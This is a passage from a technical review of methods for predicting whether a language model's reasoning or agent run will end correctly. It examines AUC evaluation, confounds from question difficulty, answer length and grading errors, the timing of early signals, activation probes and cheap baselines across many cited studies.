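| Compare attempts at the same question | Several, with both outcomes | Costly, and leaves out questions that the model always or never gets right |
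| Compare questions of equal estimated difficulty | One, plus an estimate of difficulty | Questions in the same group still differ in difficulty |

A question-only baseline is the easiest check to add to existing work, but it needs to predict difficulty well. A score that beats only a weak baseline may just be a better measure of difficulty. Bulut's baseline used simple features of the text, and a probe of the model's activations before it starts writing would probably do better. The comparison should also use questions the predictor was not trained on, because it could otherwise memorise which ones are hard.

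Comparing attempts at the same question is the only one of the three methods that holds difficulty exactly constant. If the model's chance of success is $p$ and it makes $r$ attempts, the probability of getting at least one correct and one incorrect attempt is

$$1 - p^r - (1-p)^r.$$

If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, the chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers is 34% with four attempts and 81% with 16. If the model is correct 99% of the time, the chance is only 15% with 16 attempts. Tests of strong models therefore require harder questions or many more attempts. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had 142 usable tasks for one agent, with ten runs at each task. The standard error of the within-task AUC was 0.019, so they had a good chance of detecting an AUC of 0.554 but could easily have missed one of 0.53.

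The result also depends on how researchers average over questions. Weighting by the number of pairs gives the most influence to questions that the model gets right about half the time. Giving each question equal weight lets a question with a single incorrect attempt count as much as one with fifty. The two averages differed for the logit gap (0.583 and 0.615), so a paper should state which one it uses.

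Grouping questions by difficulty is a reasonable compromise when it is impractical to attempt each question many times, as with long agent runs. Grouping works better if the difficulty estimate comes from many attempts, preferably by the same model. But anyone who has those attempts can usually score them and calculate the within-question AUC directly.

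## At what point in the reasoning does the score become informative?

A score that works only on complete attempts can help choose between answers, but it can't be used to save compute by stopping failing attempts early. To find out how early a score becomes useful, researchers calculate it from only the beginning of each trace and measure how well it predicts whether the final answer is correct. They repeat this at several positions in the trace and plot AUC against position.

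### Choosing the positions

Some curves use fixed positions, such as the 48th token or the 10th step, which a developer can also use while an attempt is running. But attempts end at different times, so each point on the curve covers a different set of attempts. In the earlier example where every easy attempt scored 1 and every hard one 0, the pooled AUC was 0.9. If all the easy attempts finish before token 200, only hard attempts remain at token 300. They all have the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. The score seems to get worse, but only the mix of attempts has changed. Researchers can avoid this by using only attempts that reach the last position on the curve, but this leaves out the short ones.

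Other curves measure position as a fraction of the trace, so they include every attempt at every point. But we can't calculate that fraction without knowing the final length. An agent at step 20 may be halfway through a run of 40 steps or about to finish. Failed attempts are also often longer, so a comparison at the halfway point might compare a successful run at step 10 with a failed one at step 30. These curves show how information builds up over an attempt, but not how well a monitor would do at step 20.

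Researchers can also calculate the score wherever the model gives a trial answer, or ask for a trial answer after each step. In *STEP*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) did the latter with multiple-choice questions. They cut finished traces after each step, added "Final Answer:" and recorded the probability of the option the model eventually chose. The average of these probabilities had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.92, depending on the model and benchmark. Giving later steps more weight raised the AUC slightly, and giving earlier steps more weight lowered it.

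In Yu and colleagues' plots, the option the model eventually chooses has a higher probability in correct attempts from the first step. A developer couldn't have used this probability to predict success at that step, because nobody knew yet which option the model would choose. The gap between the two most likely options doesn't require this knowledge, and its average predicted correctness almost as well (0.742 compared with 0.752 for a Qwen model on MMLU). But that average also covers the whole trace, so it doesn't show how early a prediction is possible.

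### Forecasting an answer and checking one

A score can only be used to forecast whether an answer will be right until the answer appears in the text, after which it can also be used to check it. In the pen problem, Attempt A reaches the answer at step 3 with "42 ÷ 6 = 7" and repeats it at step 4, so a score calculated just before step 4 can already be used to check the result. The two attempts are word for word the same through step 1, so no score based on the text up to that point can distinguish them.

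Checking an answer is enough to decide whether to accept it, or whether a model that keeps re-examining it can stop. Avoiding the computation that leads to a wrong answer requires predicting the error before the answer appears. An AUC from the middle of a trace could measure either checking or prediction, unless the researchers have made sure that the text doesn't yet contain an answer.

### Token confidence along the trace

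To find weak passages in a trace, Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, averages the token confidence $C_t$ defined earlier over a sliding window $G_i$ of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. This gives the group confidence:

$$C_{G_i} = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t \in G_i} C_t.$$

| Measure | How it is calculated | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | Average over all tokens | At the end, or so far |
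| Bottom-10% confidence | Average of the lowest 10% of group confidences | At the end |
| Lowest group confidence | Lowest group confidence in the trace | At the end, or so far |
| Tail confidence | Average over the last 2,048 tokens | At the end |

Fu and colleagues plotted these measures for 4,096 attempts at each of 30 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. Bottom-10% and tail confidence separated correct from incorrect attempts better than mean confidence did. Fu and colleagues don't report an AUC, and their plots combine all 30 problems, so the separation could largely reflect differences in difficulty between the problems.

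Their voting results are better evidence about individual attempts, because each vote is between answers to the same problem. These are the accuracies on HMMT with 512 attempts per problem.

| Model | Majority vote | Vote weighted by mean confidence | Best 10% by bottom-10% confidence | Best 10% by tail confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 69.6% | 69.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
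| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

Keeping the attempts with the most confident endings (the last 2,048 tokens) helped DeepSeek-8B a lot, made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B and made GPT-OSS-120B worse. Those tokens usually include the final answer, so the gain for DeepSeek-8B may come from scoring that answer rather than the reasoning before it.

DeepConf can also use the lowest group confidence to stop attempts early. It first completes 16 attempts at the question and sets a threshold from their scores. It then stops any new attempt whose group confidence falls below the threshold. The lowest value so far cannot rise, so an attempt stopped this way would still have been below the threshold at the end. Because each question has its own threshold, the method compares attempts at equal difficulty. DeepConf used up to 84.7% fewer tokens than ordinary voting, though part of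 the reduction comes from a second rule that stops sampling once the answers agree.

A learned model can use more of the confidence curve than these averages do. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, on the sequence of token confidences, without showing it the question or the text. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to sample 128 attempts at each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, and tested the network on questions held out from training.

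NeuralConf had a higher AUC than tail confidence at every input length from 4 to 2,048 tokens. To find which parts of the trace were informative, Liu and colleagues moved a 64-token window along it. Windows closer to the end generally had a higher AUC, and the last part of a trace was usually more informative than a first part of the same length. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that certainty mostly reflects the question early on and becomes more informative about the attempt later.

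The AUCs again combine different questions, and the gains in voting were small. NeuralConf raised accuracy over a majority vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, the largest gain is about two more correct answers. On ReClor, a harder test of logical reading, the AUC was modestly above chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and much higher for a 7-billion-parameter one.

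*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much earlier signal. The researchers calculate three measures of uncertainty, including entropy, at every token. They summarise each measure by its average over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter of the trace, and by the slope and goodness of fit of a straight line. A simple classifier uses this "uncertainty trace profile" to predict whether the answer is correct.

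On GSM8K, the profile had an AUC between 0.73 and 0.81 for five small models, compared with 0.49 to 0.73 for average confidence over the trace. Incorrect traces usually had higher uncertainty, which also fell less as the trace went on. The best AUC from only the first 300 tokens was 0.801, almost the same as the 0.807 from complete traces. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles, the AUC for complete traces ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, and the early results were noisier.

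These results don't yet show that 300 tokens are enough to forecast the outcome. Solutions to grade-school word problems are often only a few hundred tokens long, so many traces may already contain an answer by then, and Grünefeld and colleagues don't check for this. They also have only one attempt per question, so the profile could reflect how difficult each question is.

### Probes before and after a trial answer

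In the study of trial answers described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a probe could predict that a trial answer would be correct before the model wrote it. They split the text before each trial answer into paragraphs and applied a probe at the end of each one. They used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on problems from MATH.

| Position in the text leading up to the trial answer | Accuracy of the probe |
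|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| Peak | 79% |

The AUC also rose as the reasoning approached the answer. About 77% of the trial answers in this dataset were correct, so always predicting "correct" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best.

Most of these predictions also come after the model has already given an answer. The test traces contain about seven trial answers each, so only about one in seven is a first answer. The later ones often come from the model rechecking its work. If the model has already written "7" and is about to write it again, the probe can predict the next trial answer by checking the previous one. The results show that the activations contain information about the next answer, but not that they did so before the model had given any answer.

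The probes' AUC of more than 0.9 on the AIME is also less certain than it seems, because it comes from 104 trial answers to 25 problems, and answers to the same problem are not independent.

### Predicting correctness before any answer

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) gives the most careful test of whether a probe can forecast correctness, and describes what went wrong in earlier versions. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and applies the same 48 layers four times to each token. Most questions are artificial logic puzzles that give a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

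In the earlier test, Kirin cut each attempt where the model wrote "FINAL ANSWER" and trained a probe on the activations before the cut. On 680 puzzles, the probe had an AUC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for a baseline that included the text's length and token confidence. A later check of 1,557 attempts found that 56% had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut, although Kirin had originally described the result as "strictly pre-answer". The model would write, for example, "Therefore, the statement is True" and then repeat this on the answer line. In those attempts, the probe could have been evaluating an answer already in the text instead of predicting whether a future answer would be correct.

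The same test on GSM8K had a different flaw. To keep the correct answer out of the text, Kirin cut each attempt at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. In the pen problem, this would cut Attempt A just before "7" at step 3. Attempt B never mentions 7, so its text would continue to the answer line and include "Each class gets 10 pens". Where the text ends therefore depends on whether the attempt is correct, and a probe can use this to predict correctness without learning anything about the reasoning.

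Many of the GSM8K labels were also misleading, because attempts were limited to 224 tokens. In a repeat on 600 other problems, 60.6% of attempts counted as correct with that limit. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the attempts that gave a readable answer were correct. The original probe may therefore have mainly predicted which attempts would reach the token limit before finishing.

Kirin then designed a test that excludes attempts with an early answer. He generated attempts at about 600 new puzzles and wrote a program to detect whether an attempt had stated an answer. He set the cut at 48 tokens without looking at the labels, because this was the latest point at which at least 75% of the training attempts had not yet given an answer. He finalized the detector and the analysis before looking at any results.

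In the test set, 412 attempts had no detected answer in the first 48 tokens, and 45 of them were wrong. On these attempts, the probe had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence (95% interval for the difference: 0.129 to 0.365). The detector had missed answers in bold type in 15 attempts, but excluding those attempts made the difference slightly larger.

The activations may not contain more information than the text. A fine-tuned language model that read the same 48 tokens had an AUC of 0.770, about the same as the probe. (When Kirin marked attempts by the first answer they gave instead of the last, this fell to 0.523, while the probe's AUC was 0.777.)

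Difficulty also explains much of the result. The number of reasoning steps a puzzle needs and the length of its prompt had an AUC of 0.686 by themselves. Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline.

| Predictor after 48 tokens, second set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
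| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding the activations to a baseline of token confidence alone raised the AUC by 0.153. When the baseline also included the facts about the puzzle, the gain was 0.053, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether this smaller gain was distinguishable from zero depended on how the data were divided. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random splits, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them.

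Comparing attempts at the same puzzle gives a clearer result. In 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect attempt, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. So the probe can predict more than difficulty, at least for this model and these puzzles. After a few tokens, Bulut's probe was no better than chance at comparing attempts at the same problem, but the two tests differ in model, task and length. Kirin's attempts were at most 448 tokens long, so 48 tokens could be a substantial part of the reasoning.

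The probe seems to have detected attempts that were about to answer too soon. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect attempt answered before the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. Kirin found this after the main result was known, so it needs confirmation. A simple classifier based on the words in the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe, which suggests that signs of an early answer are already visible in the text.

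The result has not been reproduced elsewhere. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 same-question pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic puzzles with a second version of Ouro, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Both results are compatible with either chance or a modest signal.

### When an agent's confidence becomes useful

For agents that search the web, stated confidence seems to become informative mostly at the end of a run. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 27 billion to a trillion parameters on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Each agent attempted every task eight times, using up to 80 searches and page visits, and stated its confidence at every step. The researchers also calculated four measures from the token probabilities and divided each run of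 at least 11 steps into ten equal parts.

No measure had an average AUC above 0.60 halfway through the run, and all were still below 0.70 at 90%. Stated confidence reached 0.85 at the end. Taking the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway figure only to 0.62, and classifiers that combined five measures did no better than stated confidence alone. These AUCs also combine different tasks, so the measures may be even worse at separating correct from incorrect runs of the same task.

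Li and colleagues attribute the late rise to "path switching". An agent often abandons one line of search for another, so its earlier confidence refers to a plan it no longer follows. In one run, an agent looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador had a confidence of 70% in its first search, then changed direction twice before finding the right person. Phrases such as "let me try a different approach" appeared in 87% of BrowseComp runs, on average 8.5 times per run.

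Confidence became more informative after the last switch. The researchers divided BrowseComp tasks into three groups by how many of one model's eight runs succeeded. Across the groups, the AUC was 0.49–0.57 one step before the last switch and 0.74–0.82 five steps after it. But we only know which switch was the last once the run is over. The later steps are also closer to the end of the run, where confidence is more informative anyway, so the higher AUC doesn't prove that path switching is the cause.

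The wording of the question may contribute to the weak early results. In the main experiment, agents stated how likely the next action was to find useful information, not how likely the run was to succeed. An agent can reasonably expect a useful search result and still fail the task. However, two other prompts about the final answer produced the same pattern for one model on two benchmarks.

The delay varies by task and measure. On TerminalBench, where agents work at a computer's command line, stated confidence already had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Agents changed direction less often there, perhaps because commands alter files and make it harder to start again. On BrowseComp, a second model that checked for signs such as repeated failed searches had an AUC of 0.68 at the halfway point, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence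 had the higher AUC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the monitor.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict these results in *TRACER*, where they claim that their score gives early warning of failure. (TRACER is unrelated to the TRACE method described earlier.) They tested agents that help simulated customers of airlines, shops and phone companies. At each step, TRACER takes the largest of four weighted warning signs: improbable words, repetition, a mismatch between an action and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. It then combines the highest-risk steps into a score for the run. Over complete runs, this score had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.81.

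One test of early warning set a score threshold and recorded when each failed run first crossed it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 68% of failed airline runs, 97% of failed retail runs and 97% of failed telecom runs crossed it in the first fifth of the run.

| | Li and colleagues | Tayebati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main tasks | Web research | Customer service |
| Score | Stated confidence and token probabilities | Token probabilities, repetition and mismatches |
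| Runs in the early test | Successful and failed | Failed only |
| Early result | AUC of at most 0.60 at the halfway point | 68% to 97% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's failed runs cross the threshold in the first fifth |

The tasks and scores could explain part of the difference. Customer service agents change bookings and accounts, so their early actions may matter more, as they do on TerminalBench. TRACER also detects repetition, much like the monitor that did better than stated confidence on BrowseComp.

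But the choice of runs matters more, because we can't tell how often successful runs also cross the threshold. Without that information, a detection rate can be misleading. An alarm that went off at the first step of every run would detect every failure in the first fifth of the run. In Li and colleagues' data, a confidence below 90% at the halfway point identified 96% of the failed runs, but only 64% of the runs it flagged went on to fail, compared with 62% of all runs.

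TRACER's own AUC suggests a similar problem. It was 0.673 on Gemini's retail runs when each run was scored as a whole. If the scores of failed and successful runs are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that catches 97% of failed runs also flags about 90% of successful ones. This is only a rough guide, because the early alarms use scores for single steps. Semantic entropy, one of the measures TRACER was compared with, had an AUC of just 0.556 on the same runs and still "detected" 66% of failures in the first fifth of the run.

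The two papers don't contradict each other, because Li and colleagues measured how well early scores separate successful from failed runs, while Tayebati and colleagues measured how soon failed runs trigger an alarm. To show that TRACER gives useful early warning, Tayebati and colleagues would also need to report how many successful runs cross the same threshold in their first few steps.

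## Can answer length, faulty grading or measurement errors produce a high AUC?

Models often write more when they get a question wrong, for example because they get stuck and keep trying new approaches. A score can therefore have a high AUC just because it tracks the length of an attempt. Mistakes in grading or test design can also raise the AUC, even if the score contains no information about the reasoning.

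### Length as a predictor

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested how well length alone predicts correctness by ranking shorter attempts above longer ones. Eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered 1,171 questions eight times each. The AUC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended maths problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice benchmarks.

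For all eight models, the AUC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks combined than on MATH. Part of this drop is probably because two of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. The AUCs are also pooled across questions, so length may predict correctness mainly because hard questions need long solutions.

Researchers disagree about whether training a model to reason creates this signal. According to Althoubi, Devic and colleagues (2026) found AUCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models but only 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and attributed the difference to reasoning training. Althoubi found almost no difference on MATH, with a mean AUC of 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four non-reasoning ones. The highest AUC, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B, which had no reasoning training. Althoubi thinks the results differ because Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice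 questions, where answers vary little in length.

The MATH results show that length can predict correctness without reasoning training, but such training could still make length more predictive on other questions. Two of the four "non-reasoning" models were Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched off, so they had already received this training. Switching reasoning mode on raised the AUC of length slightly, from 0.838 to 0.868 for the smaller model and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the larger one.

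Longer attempts are not always worse. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) found that most models did slightly better with longer traces. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average F1 of 0.50 on the shortest quarter of its traces and 0.58 on the longest quarter.

Training can also change the length of attempts without making them less accurate. In *ShorterBetter*, Yi, Wang and Li (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and for staying close to the length of the shortest correct attempt in a group of eight. This shortened their output by 50% to 80% with no overall loss of accuracy. On the AIME, a 7-billion-parameter model's average attempt fell from 11,382 tokens to 5,288. A developer who rejected all attempts above 8,000 tokens would need a new threshold after such training.

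### Comparing attempts of similar length

One way to control for length is to compare only attempts of similar length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, tested three reasoning models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. They sorted each model's attempts at each benchmark by length, split them into ten equal groups and averaged the AUCs within the groups. This reduced the AUC of length itself from 0.686 to 0.524. It stayed slightly above 0.5, probably because lengths still varied a little within each group.

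| Score | What it measures | Ordinary AUC | AUC at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | How much the token probabilities change when small random changes are made to the model's weights | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Maximum entropy | Entropy at the most uncertain token | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Mean entropy | Average entropy over all tokens | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy | How much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.678 | 0.660 |
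| U-Lens | Mean entropy multiplied by an internal signal of doubt | 0.711 | 0.692 |

TokUR had a higher AUC than mean entropy before the adjustment and a much lower one after it. TokUR adds up a value for every token, so it tends to grow with length. Maximum entropy has a similar problem, because a longer trace is more likely to contain a very uncertain token. U-Lens, which Braun and colleagues developed, had the highest AUC both times.

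Matching attempts by length does not fully control for difficulty, since two attempts of the same length may be at questions that differ greatly in difficulty. It also leaves few errors in each group. At an accuracy of 80%, a group of 100 attempts contains 20 errors on average, and groups of short attempts usually contain fewer.

Another method is to predict the score from the length and keep only the part that length doesn't explain. Althoubi did this with the number of hedging words, such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps". For Qwen3-8B on MATH, scoring attempts higher when they had fewer hedging words gave an AUC of 0.807. Adjusting for length lowered the AUC to 0.474, so the original result came almost entirely from length.

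Hedging can be associated with wrong answers even among attempts of the same length. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong attempts while holding the model, the question and the length constant. On H-ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles, wrong attempts contained 0.44 more hedging words per 1,000 characters (95% interval 0.18 to 0.69). On another set of tasks, the difference was in the same direction, but the interval included zero.

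These adjustments can also remove useful information. If doubt makes a model both hedge and write more, controlling for length removes part of the effect of doubt on the score. A score with an adjusted AUC near 0.5 adds little predictive information beyond length, but it may still respond to doubt.

### Making a trace longer without changing the answer

Braun and colleagues also tested directly how length affects scores. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 easy questions, such as what colour snow is, and recorded the answers it gave without any reasoning. They then filled the reasoning section with "1, 2, 3" and so on, up to 20,000 tokens, and checked that the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

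TokUR and the summed negative log-probability indicated increasing uncertainty, because every extra token added to the total. Mean entropy and other averages moved towards their values for the counting text. The internal doubt signal in U-Lens changed modestly and then levelled off, because it comes from a single position at the end of the reasoning.

So length alone can raise or lower a score, depending on how the score combines the tokens. Real reasoning is much less predictable than counting, so the effects in ordinary traces may be smaller. But models sometimes pad their traces with repetition, as Phi-4-Reasoning did.

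### Random grading errors

A program can check a number or an option letter, but free-text answers need a more flexible grader. Many researchers use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer in the same order. If the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" gets a ROUGE-L F1 of 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" gets only 0.29 because five of its six words are not in the reference. With the common threshold of 0.5, the grader marks this correct answer as wrong.

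*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) shows that the effect of such mistakes depends on whether they are related to the score. Suppose they are unrelated to the score, both among really correct attempts and among really incorrect ones. Let $u$ be the share of attempts marked correct that really are correct, $v$ the share of attempts marked incorrect that really are incorrect, and $A$ the true AUC. The measured AUC compares an attempt marked correct with one marked incorrect, and either mark can be right or wrong, so there are four cases.

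| Attempt marked correct is really | Attempt marked incorrect is really | Probability | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Incorrect | $uv$ | $A$ |
| Incorrect | Correct | $(1-u)(1-v)$ | $1-A$ |
| Correct | Correct | $u(1-v)$ | ½ |
| Incorrect | Incorrect | $(1-u)v$ | ½ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (u + v - 1)\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

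The factor $u+v-1$ is 1 for a perfect grader and smaller for one that makes mistakes, so random errors pull the AUC towards 0.5. The factor is the same for every score tested on the same attempts, so if it is positive, random errors don't change which score is best. They do make the differences between scores smaller and harder to detect.

Random grading errors lower the measured AUC more when most attempts are correct. Suppose the true AUC is 0.80 and the grader mislabels 5% of correct attempts and 5% of incorrect ones. If half of the attempts are correct, 5% of those marked incorrect are actually correct, and the measured AUC is 0.77. If 95% of the attempts are correct, half of those marked incorrect are actually correct, and the measured AUC falls to 0.65.

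### Grading errors related to the score

A grader can make a useless score look predictive if the same property affects both the score and the grader's errors. Suppose there are 100 short and 100 long attempts, with 50 correct in each group. A score that gives every short attempt 1 and every long attempt 0 has a true AUC of 0.5. If the grader wrongly accepts 10 of the incorrect short attempts and wrongly rejects 15 of the correct long ones, the measured AUC rises to about 0.63.

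| | Score | Really correct | Really incorrect | Marked correct | Marked incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attempts | 1 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Long attempts | 0 | 50 | 50 | 35 | 65 |
| Total | | 100 | 100 | 95 | 105 |

According to the grader, 60 of the 95 correct attempts and 40 of the 105 incorrect attempts have a score of 1. The formula for scores with two values gives

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}} = \frac{1 + 60/95 - 40/105}{2} = 0.63.$$

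The useless score can even have a higher measured AUC than a useful one. Suppose a second score has a true AUC of 0.65 and is unrelated to length. The grader's mistakes are random with respect to this score, so the earlier formula applies, with $u = 85/95$ and $v = 90/105$. The measured AUC is 0.61, lower than the 0.63 for length, even though the grader was right on 175 of the 200 attempts.

Santilli and colleagues found this problem when they tested eight uncertainty scores with seven ways of grading, on four question-answering datasets and four models with about 7 billion parameters. Each grader compared words, compared vector representations of the answers, or used another language model as a judge. Changing the grader changed which scores did best. Answer length was competitive when the grader compared words or vectors, but came last when a language model did the grading.

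The researchers had four people check each of 450 answers against the reference answer to find out which graders to trust. The language-model judges agreed with people most. For many of the other graders, agreement depended heavily on the score threshold for counting an answer as correct, and at some thresholds it was no better than chance. The best threshold also varied between datasets.

Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend using a language model as the grader, after checking its grades against human grades on the same task. They warn that using the same model to grade and to score could inflate the AUC. For example, a model that tends to give high scores to a certain kind of wrong answer may also mark those answers correct. Showing the grader the reference answer should reduce such mistakes but won't always prevent them. Using two different models may not remove the problem either,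 because both can favor the same style of writing.

Exact grading avoids most of these problems, but on multiple-choice questions it counts lucky guesses as correct. Althoubi calculates how much this limits the AUC if a model either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let $a$ be its accuracy, $c$ the chance of guessing correctly and $K$ the share of questions where it knows the answer. Then $a = K + (1-K)c$, so

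$$K = \frac{a-c}{1-c}, \qquad \text{highest possible AUC} = \frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{K}{a}\right).$$

A perfect score would rank every answer the model knew above every wrong one, but it could not distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B had an accuracy of 38.6% on GPQA, which has four options per question. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and the highest possible AUC is 0.735. Agreement between its answers had an AUC of 0.605, which is weak, but comparing it with results for open-ended questions makes it look weaker than it is.

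### Errors in the test itself

If attempts at the same question are in both the training and test data, a probe can get a high AUC by memorising which questions the model usually gets right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest. A probe that has only memorised which questions are in which half has an AUC of 0.90 on new attempts at those questions, but 0.5 on new questions.

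The AUC may apply only to one type of question, even if the training and test data share no questions. Braun and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 4's activations. The probes' average AUC was 0.81 on new questions from the benchmark used for training and 0.65 on the other benchmarks.

Some tests show a judge two answers and count how often it picks the correct one. If the correct answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first option gets a perfect score. Weng and Huang (2026) avoided this in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* by showing each pair in both orders. They tested models that check statements about videos, such as a claim about which of three cups hides an object while someone shuffles them.

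They also made pairs of videos with the same two statements, where the statement that was right for one video was wrong for the other. Four models that answered without reasoning were right about 49% to 53% of individual videos, but right about both videos in only 2% to 9% of pairs. Guessing independently on each video would get 25% of pairs right. The models usually gave the same answer for both videos, which the accuracy on individual videos doesn't show. When they wrote out their reasoning first, three of the four got 70% to 100% of the pairs right.

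A verifier that misses all subtle errors can still get a high AUC if the test contains only obvious ones. Weng and Huang measured how often a model scored the correct sequence of cup positions above an incorrect one, which is an AUC for those pairs. Qwen3-VL's AUC was 0.935 when the incorrect sequence started under a visibly wrong cup. It fell to 0.500, which is chance level, when the incorrect sequence had the right start and end but an error in between.

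Leaving out attempts without a readable answer can also remove many failures from a test. Braun and colleagues excluded attempts that reached the token limit or had no answer their program could extract. For Qwen3.5 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, an average of 926 of 1,000 attempts remained, of which 87% were correct and about 120 were wrong. If the 74 excluded attempts count as failures, the test omits 38% of the failures.

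Counting unreadable answers as wrong can also distort the AUC. In Althoubi's tests, Gemma 3 models sometimes gave a calculated value instead of an option letter. These attempts tended to be longer, so marking them wrong raised the AUC of length. Such an AUC partly measures whether the model follows the required format, much as Kirin's labels partly measured whether the model finished within the token limit. Researchers can report how many answers were unreadable and calculate the AUC with and without them.

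A score based on the probability of an answer can also be measured at the wrong token. Weng and Huang originally compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the first token after the prompt. But one of their models, GLM-4.5V, writes its letter later, inside a special answer box. At the first token, "A" and "B" together had less than 1% of the probability, so comparing them gave little information about the model's eventual answer. They then had each model write some short answers, found where it put the letter, and recalculated the scores at that position.

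On the test with visibly wrong starts, the correction raised GLM's AUC from 0.894 to 0.958 with video but lowered it from 0.792 to 0.657 with a text description of the events. Checking how much probability the possible answers have at the chosen token is an easy way to detect such errors, but it misses some. For another model, Molmo2, "A" and "B" already had 99.99% of the probability at the original position, yet moving to the corrected position raised accuracy on one test from 30.5% to 37.5%.

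Researchers should also decide before the test whether a high or low score indicates a correct answer. Choosing the direction afterwards turns an AUC of 0.45 into 0.55, so even a useless score never gets an AUC below 0.5.

### Cheap baselines

A new score is only worth computing if it predicts correctness better than information already available. The following baselines need little or no extra computation, except agreement, which needs several attempts.

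| Baseline | What it needs | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Number of tokens | Whether the score mainly tracks how much the model wrote |
| Question-only prediction | The question | Whether the score mainly tracks difficulty |
| Step number | An agent's position in its run | Whether the score mainly tracks how long the run has lasted |
| Mean log-probability or entropy | Token probabilities | Whether ordinary token confidence works as well |
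| Word counts | The text of the attempt | Whether obvious signs, such as hedging, are enough |
| Agreement | Several attempts at each question | Whether comparing answers works as well |

It isn't enough to compare the AUC of the new score with that of each baseline, because a weaker score can add more information than a stronger one. Suppose length has an AUC of 0.70. A new score that also has an AUC of 0.70 but gives exactly the same ranking adds nothing. Another score has an AUC of only 0.60 but is unrelated to length among both correct and incorrect attempts. If both measures are normally distributed with equal spread in the two groups, the best combination has an AUC of

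$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\Phi^{-1}(0.70)^2 + \Phi^{-1}(0.60)^2}\right) = 0.72.$$

As with question-only baselines, the most useful test is therefore how much the new score adds to the baselines on new questions, preferably from a different benchmark. Althoubi trained a predictor on MATH that used agreement and five other signals, including length and a probe. Its AUC was on average 0.012 higher than that of agreement alone across all five benchmarks, including MATH, but 0.0003 lower on the four not used in training.

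## Does a high score mean that the intermediate steps are correct?

The tests so far compare scores with whether the final answer is correct. But an attempt can reach the right answer even if one of its steps is wrong, and a valid step can be followed by a mistake. We therefore have to decide whether a step's score should measure if the step is valid or how likely the attempt is to end correctly from there.

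*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) counts a step as wrong if its conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. The steps after an error are hard to judge, because a model can divide perfectly well but start from the wrong number. Researchers therefore often look only for the first wrong step. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) instead defines the quality of a step as a probability of success:

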